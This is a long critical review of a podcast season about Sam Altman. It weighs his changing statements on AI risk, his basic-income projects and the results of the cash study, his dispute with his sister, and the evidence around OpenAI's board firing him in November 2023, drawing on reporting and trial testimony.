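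In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already a sensation, Altman still described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Huet mentions that technology leaders signed such statements but not that Altman was one of them. By that autumn he was clearly more cheerful. Shortly before he was fired, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct and that "we're heading towards the best world ever".

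Altman may have changed his mind. In 2015 nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, and by 2023 the leading systems were chatbots that had learned from human writing and mostly did what users asked, which could have reassured him. But over the same years OpenAI acquired customers, investors and regulators, which gave him a reason to soften his tone even if his views hadn't changed. In October 2025 he was still fairly calm. He worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

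His statements in 2026 are a better test because they changed so quickly. In August he regretted making AI seem "scary", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. Early the next month he warned that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). He then posted that humanity must avoid losing control of AI and also stop one person, company or country from gaining enormous power through it (Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026).

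The Hugging Face hack, which Altman calls a wake-up call, was already in the news in July, so it can't explain why he sounded relaxed in August and grave in September. He wasn't just following public opinion either, because he spoke to Axios about a week before the researcher's resignation set off the wider alarm. He knew what OpenAI's coming models could do, and that might have frightened him. But talking about "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" was also good advertising, because he was about to release one of them.

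Huet is right that Altman's tone varies with the occasion, but his words alone cannot prove her explanation. Actions against his own interests would be better evidence. Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would pause development if he had to, whatever his investors thought. He also called OpenAI's planned stock market listing "ill-timed" because of the safety concerns and said it would not happen until 2027. The delay is some evidence of sincerity if safety is the real reason, though a pause in development would be much stronger evidence.

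Some of Altman's statements about AI risk only appear to contradict each other. In October 2026, critics were horrified that he wanted the world to accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026). The same day, Fortune published his view that a 10 percent risk of extinction was unacceptable. A person can hold both views, since accepting some harm does not require accepting that risk of extinction.

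### Basic income and Worldcoin

Part 4 is about Altman's prediction that AI will put many people out of work, and Huet presents UBI as his solution. He started a study of cash payments in 2016, while he was running YC. He also started Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes with a silver orb and registers them in a database in exchange for digital currency. The aim was to use the database to pay everyone a basic income one day.

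Huet objects that Altman is "offering fixes to the problems that his own technology will create". She imagines a world in which nobody works for money and everyone lives on monthly cheques from "Sam Altman's income distribution system". This is the best argument in the episode, because it would hold even if Altman had good intentions. Whoever controls the payments has power over the people who depend on them. But the argument applies mainly to Worldcoin. An elected government could pay UBI out of taxes without giving Altman any say, and his study only tested what people do with the money.

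### Annie Altman and the conditions on help

Huet's other argument is about his sister, Annie. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Altman says in public that everyone should receive cash without conditions.
2. When Annie needed money, he attached conditions to his help.
3. A man who does not follow a principle with his own family is less likely to follow it with strangers.
4. The public should therefore put less trust in his promises about the future.

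The third step is implicit, but Huet needs it to reach the conclusion.

She has good evidence for the second. Besides the email asking for bank statements, Annie reads out one in which Altman apologises and says he "should have kept sending you money without conditions". He says the family had concerns and he had wanted to let their mother decide. Annie found the timing telling, because New York magazine's fact-checkers had already contacted him and the magazine published a profile that mentioned her the next day. Altman's stated reason for writing was that it was almost Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement. Whatever his motive, the email confirms that there had been conditions.

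Altman and Annie's mother said in a statement that the family still offers Annie money, and asked people to treat her with compassion. In 2022 Altman offered to buy a house for Annie to live in, but she refused because it would not be in her name. So the quarrel was partly about control as well as money. Huet had evidence for parts of Annie's account but also had doubts about her, and admits that she went back and forth about what to include.

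She told Jamali that she wanted listeners to hear from Annie directly, and that insecure housing is the kind of problem UBI is supposed to address. She found the contrast with Altman's speeches about abundance "really compelling". Annie later sued her brother for alleged abuse, which he denies. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit as untimely but let her refile, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman Sister's Abuse Claims Against Him Dismissed for Now* (2026).

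Altman's dealings with his sister don't show whether UBI is a good policy, which it could be even if he were a hypocrite. They are also weak evidence about his public promises. People who give money to a relative worry about her and have a history with her, whereas a government that pays everyone the same amount doesn't have to judge anyone. That is much of UBI's appeal, and someone who found it hard to help his sister without conditions might favour UBI for that reason.

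Annie's story matters more if Altman himself would run the payments, as he might through Worldcoin. He could easily afford to help her, yet he held back when he doubted that unconditional money was good for her. OpenAI's record on openness and limited profits is much more relevant evidence for judging his promises to the public.

### The results of the cash study

The results of Altman's study came out in July 2024, less than a month after the season ended. By then the study belonged to OpenResearch, a nonprofit that began in 2015 as YC Research, according to OpenResearch's *Research organization with a startup mentality*. OpenAI paid $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, and research grants helped fund the analysis, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

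*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household income averaged about $29,900 before the study. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group. Because the groups were chosen at random, later differences between them are good evidence of the larger payments' effects.

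People who received $1,000 worked a little less. The researchers revised their estimates in January 2026, and the drop in the share of people working or looking for work roughly doubled:

| Effect of the larger payment | July 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's yearly income, not counting the payments | down $1,500 | down $1,800 |
| Share in the labour market | down 2.0 points | down 4.1 points |
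| Weekly hours of work | down 1.3 to 1.4 | down 1 to 2 |
| Household income lost for each dollar received | at least 21 cents | about 28 cents |

Participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues saw no significant effect on degrees or on starting a business. Participants felt better in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second. OpenResearch's own report, as quoted by Futurism, found the same pattern for stress and food insecurity and said cash alone could not solve the high cost of housing. That is a reason for caution about Part 4, where Huet describes Annie's housing troubles as the sort of cycle UBI is meant to break.

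Readers drew different conclusions from cash experiments like this one. *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (Landry, 2024) quotes one headline in which no-strings cash "leaves the poor worse off". Bloomberg headlined its own report *Sam Altman-Backed Study Bolsters Support for Basic Income* (2024). Elizabeth Rhodes, the study's research director, told The 19th (2024) that asking whether cash is good is like asking whether food is good. The findings support neither headline very well. People spent more and worked slightly less, a real benefit at a moderate cost in earnings, but the money did not transform their lives.

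The study is also weak evidence about the future Altman had in mind. The payments went only to people on low incomes, stopped after three years and came from donors, so nobody's taxes rose to cover them. Wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly at the time. If AI had eliminated most jobs, a small drop in working hours would hardly matter, and the difficult questions would be who pays and how much.

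Altman has since moved away from UBI. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Theo Von in 2025, "I used to be really excited about things like UBI." He now wants people to own a share of what AI creates. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he said fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and suggested public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for everyone. He also admitted that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected and that his intuitions were "just off", according to TIME's *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*.

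Huet's worry about power applies to these proposals too. A government could run a wealth fund independently of OpenAI, but people who received computing power instead of cash would depend on the companies that own the computers.

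## The November 2023 firing and the judgement that Altman is "slippery"

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora. Any four of them could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. In Part 5, Huet describes how four of them fired Altman and how he got his job back, then asks whether people can believe what he tells them.

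### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, co-authored a paper that briefly compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Shirin Ghaffary says parts of it made Anthropic look like the safer company. Huet finds the remarks "pretty benign", but they upset Altman. According to Bloomberg's reporting, he approached directors one at a time to win votes for removing Toner, and sometimes told them falsely that others agreed. An unnamed source said he had quoted one director as saying Toner had "obviously got to go", when that director supported her. OpenAI replied that Altman remembers these conversations differently.

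Toner had made the accusation under her own name a month before Part 5 came out. She told The TED AI Show that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out, and that the directors were already discussing whether to fire him.

Later reporting supports the unnamed source. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published an excerpt from her biography of Altman in March 2025. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the excerpt's findings, including that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave because of the paper, though McCauley had said no such thing. Altman has admitted trying to remove directors, but not misquoting anyone. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that he had had problems with several directors, who disliked "the way that I tried to get them off the board", as Futurism reported in January 2025.

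Like Altman, Sutskever disapproved of the paper, though he was one of the four directors who fired Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn evidence from October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, he calls it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and says he supported removing Toner "at least at one point". Huet's listeners would not guess that he held these views.

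### From the firing to the return

The four directors planned in secret because they thought Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he found out. They left out Brockman, his closest ally, and told Microsoft only minutes before they told Altman. They voted on a video call on 16 November, according to *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai's summary of Hagey's excerpt. The other events in this table come from Part 5.

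| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Altman speaks at an international summit in San Francisco and then to artists in Oakland. Sutskever texts him to arrange a call for noon the next day. |
| Friday 17 November | Altman joins the call from Las Vegas, and Sutskever tells him the decision. At 12:23 Brockman joins a second call and learns that he has lost his board seat. OpenAI announces the firing and names Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigns. |
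| Saturday 18 November | Investors and employees press the directors to bring Altman back. |
| Sunday 19 November | Sutskever calls a staff meeting, and hardly anyone comes. The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wants to leave. |
| Monday 20 November | At about 1:30 a.m. employees draft a letter threatening to go to Microsoft. Sutskever signs it and posts that he deeply regrets his part in the firing. |
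| Tuesday 21 November | Altman and Brockman agree to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board, and D'Angelo stays. |

The board's announcement accused Altman of being "not consistently candid" but gave no examples, so people guessed at the reason. One popular theory was that Sutskever had seen a frightening breakthrough and panicked. Geoffrey Irving, a former employee, posted that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him several times. Irving did not respond when Huet's team asked for details. Fortune (2023) reported that on the Saturday after the announcement, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the cause was a "breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety. Lightcap was not a director, so his memo is better evidence of what managers told employees than of why the board acted.

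By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of the staff had signed the letter, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Huet points out that many of them had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at an $86 billion valuation, and some investors were threatening to withdraw if Altman did not return. Ghaffary says the sale could have made many employees millionaires overnight. Huet adds that it is hard to refuse to sign when almost all of your colleagues have signed.

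### The law firm's review

As part of the deal, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company held a short press conference and published only a summary. Rachel Metz says in Part 5 that the review essentially cleared Altman of wrongdoing, but her description is too generous to him. According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Without the full findings, nobody outside the company can tell which accusations the lawyers examined or believed.

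At the press conference Altman apologised, without naming Toner, for not handling a dispute with "a former board member" with "more grace and care". Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", and said they had told the investigators so. Huet takes this as their explanation for the firing, and both women later gave much the same one under oath.

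Toner also said that people at OpenAI were afraid to criticise Altman because they had seen him retaliate. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could also lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, according to Fortune (2024). Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and should not have had such a rule. The agreements make the fear easier to understand, but they are not evidence that he personally punished anyone.

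### Whether the board could really fire Altman

Huet concludes that Altman is "slippery, especially when it comes to his words", and that people cannot be sure he means what he says. Her main example is his promise that the board could fire him. At a staff meeting in 2019, he asked Reid Hoffman, who had just joined the board, what he would do if Altman was doing a bad job. Hoffman offered to help him, but Altman pressed until Hoffman said he would fire him. In 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

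After his return, Altman added the condition that whoever can fire him has "got to have some accountability too", speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. He also said he had accepted his firing at first and had only thought about returning when some directors called him the next morning.

Both replies have some merit. Nonprofits have no shareholders who can vote out a bad board, and a chief executive who loses his job may accept it if the directors offer it back. But Altman raised the problem of accountability only after the board had used its power against him, and he set conditions for his return. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer pressed him at the 2026 trial about these conditions, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's Satya Nadella. A chief executive who helps choose the directors is harder to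 fire the next time, so this is good evidence for Huet's judgement.

Anna Makanju, an OpenAI executive who sat beside Altman at Davos, said that nobody had orchestrated his return from outside and that employees had wanted it. The employees' letter supports her, but people could sign it without trusting him. Murati and Sutskever both signed it after supplying much of the case against him. Murati testified in 2026 that she had wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

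Hoffman thought the directors were too inexperienced and said a competent board would have invited Brockman and listened to his objections. Huet can see his point, but to her he and Altman sound like people who designed a system of accountability and then shouted, "no, wait, I didn't mean it like that."

Sutskever has since agreed with Hoffman about the process. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says the board rushed it because its members were inexperienced "in board matters". That helps explain why they lost, but it does not make their complaints about Altman less accurate.

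### Huet's other examples

Altman said in 2023 that people deserved "as much time asking questions as they want". Huet, who calls him a scold, contrasts this with how he treats questions he dislikes. At Davos an interviewer asked Makanju what the five days had been like, and Altman cut in to ask whether he really wanted to spend time on "the soap opera". When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked about Musk, Altman told her that most other people asked about the technology.

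He was rude to them, but most executives avoid questions about their colleagues and rivals. He has also sat through much harder interviews since, including at least six with the New Yorker's reporters. OpenAI's decision to keep the law firm's findings private would be a better example, because the firing was a public matter and the company had the answers.

The Scarlett Johansson example is weaker. Johansson said that Altman had asked her in 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had refused. OpenAI then used a voice so like hers that it fooled people close to her. Huet leaves out OpenAI's reply that the voice belonged to another actress, cast before Altman approached Johansson. Altman did invite the comparison by posting the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI assistant. OpenAI may have treated her badly, but Huet does not identify anything false that Altman said about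 the voice.

Huet gives Altman some credit for saying that he owned no shares in OpenAI and already had enough money, though she notes that he could still want power or fame. However, he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

### What the directors thought Altman had hidden

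Near the end of Part 5, Huet says that "we may never know exactly" what the board meant by "not consistently candid". But in the TED AI interview that Huet plays, Toner had already given examples. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them wrong information about safety procedures. The episode's most serious omission is that it leaves out these complaints, though it does report the allegation that Altman lied to directors about one another's views of Toner.

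Hagey reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee that reviewed new models before release. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. He also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. These are serious charges because the board could not oversee safety if its chief executive gave it wrong information. The committee's records should show how many improvements it approved, but OpenAI has not published them.

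The $175 million Startup Fund invested in other companies. A director found out by chance in the summer of 2023 that something was odd about it, and months passed before the board learned that Altman personally owned it. Altman said he made no money from it, and OpenAI ended his ownership in 2024. Even if he made nothing, the directors needed to know about his ownership, because he had told them he had no financial interest in the company.

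Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported Toner's complaint about ChatGPT at the trial. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about its release without any warning, according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is hardly neutral, but Toner had said much the same two years earlier. One fairly innocent explanation is that Altman didn't think the release was important enough to tell the board. Josh Tyrangiel, who interviewed Altman for Businessweek, told Bloomberg (2025) that many people inside OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to fail.

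### Murati's part

Murati appears in Part 5 only as the first interim chief executive. The New York Times had reported in March 2024 that she had taken concerns about Altman to the board, and she had disputed its account. Hagey's reporting and the trial showed that she was one of the main sources of the case against him.

Sutskever had called Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati. According to Mowshowitz's list, Murati complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she raised such problems with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she promised not to share her feedback with the board.

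The directors gave almost no reasons in their announcement, partly because they did not want to expose Murati as their source. They also gave no reasons to Murati, whom they had just put in charge, and Mowshowitz notes that protecting her cannot explain that. She and other executives then gave the board 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the management team would otherwise leave. During those days Altman texted her to ask whether things were going well or badly. She replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

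In her most damaging testimony, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from review by the safety board. When she asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, his account did not match Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Hagey identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, told the jury that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that the accusation was true.

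### Sutskever's motives

Huet calls Sutskever the most tragic figure in the story and suggests he may have acted out of fear about AI safety. Ghaffary compares him to Brutus and says nobody knows his full motives. Sutskever has since explained many of them under oath.

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, so he was unhappy with Altman's management long before what Ghaffary calls the "peak of their success". He was waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", and a series of departures from the board gave him his chance. The other directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also had his own complaint,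 that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

One weakness of the memo, which the other directors should have noticed, was that Sutskever got most or all of the screenshots from Murati and did not check her claims with the people involved. He wrote that YC had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, a claim he had heard from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had not checked this with Lightcap, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

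Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony are therefore not two independent accounts. But Toner's discovery about the safety approvals and the board's discovery about the Startup Fund did not depend on Murati. Sutskever also confirmed what he had written, even though he had reasons to protect OpenAI. He still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

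Ghaffary attributes Sutskever's change of heart to pressure from colleagues. At the trial, Sutskever said he had signed the staff letter to try to save the company from destruction, according to CBS News. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission, a view he did not share.

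Sutskever also disclosed merger talks that the season missed. During that weekend, the directors talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembers Toner as its strongest supporter. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. He does not know which side proposed the merger, and nothing in his testimony suggests that Toner had planned it before the firing. The proposal gave him another reason to want Altman back, even if he still believed everything in his memo.

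### Honesty and safety

People who followed the story closely still disagree over what the fight was about. Tyrangiel told Bloomberg that the directors were purists who would sooner let OpenAI die than see it abandon its nonprofit standards. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of story helped Altman because it made ordinary complaints about his honesty look like ideology. He argues that if Hagey's facts are right, any responsible board would have fired Altman.

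The directors' testimony mostly supports Mowshowitz. Toner said there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of problems with Altman's honesty and of resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." But safety mattered too, since some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews. The New Yorker also quoted Sutskever as saying that Altman should not have "his finger on the button". A board that expected AI to become extremely dangerous had more reason to worry about a chief executive it couldn't trust.

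Altman denies that he is dishonest. He told the jury that he was "not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Farrow and Marantz, the New Yorker's reporters, spoke to more than a hundred people and found many smaller incidents but no single decisive piece of evidence. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow says that he does not consider Altman a villain. He thinks Altman hates conflict, tells people what they want to hear and often believes it when he says it. That would fit Murati's complaint that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. If Farrow is right, Altman may not have been lying deliberately, but a board still could not rely on what he told it.

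Farrow also warns against believing everything people say about Altman. Rivals had spread lurid stories about his private life, which many people in the industry repeated as common knowledge. Farrow spent months checking the stories and found no evidence for them. The case against Altman's honesty is stronger because named colleagues have testified to specific incidents.

WNYC Studios' interview includes a more recent example that fits Huet's argument. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Marantz says Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating to replace it as the Pentagon's supplier. Altman could consistently do both if OpenAI's own contract keeps those limits. But people who heard only his public statement would have thought he was standing by Anthropic, and not known that he was also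 trying to take its business.
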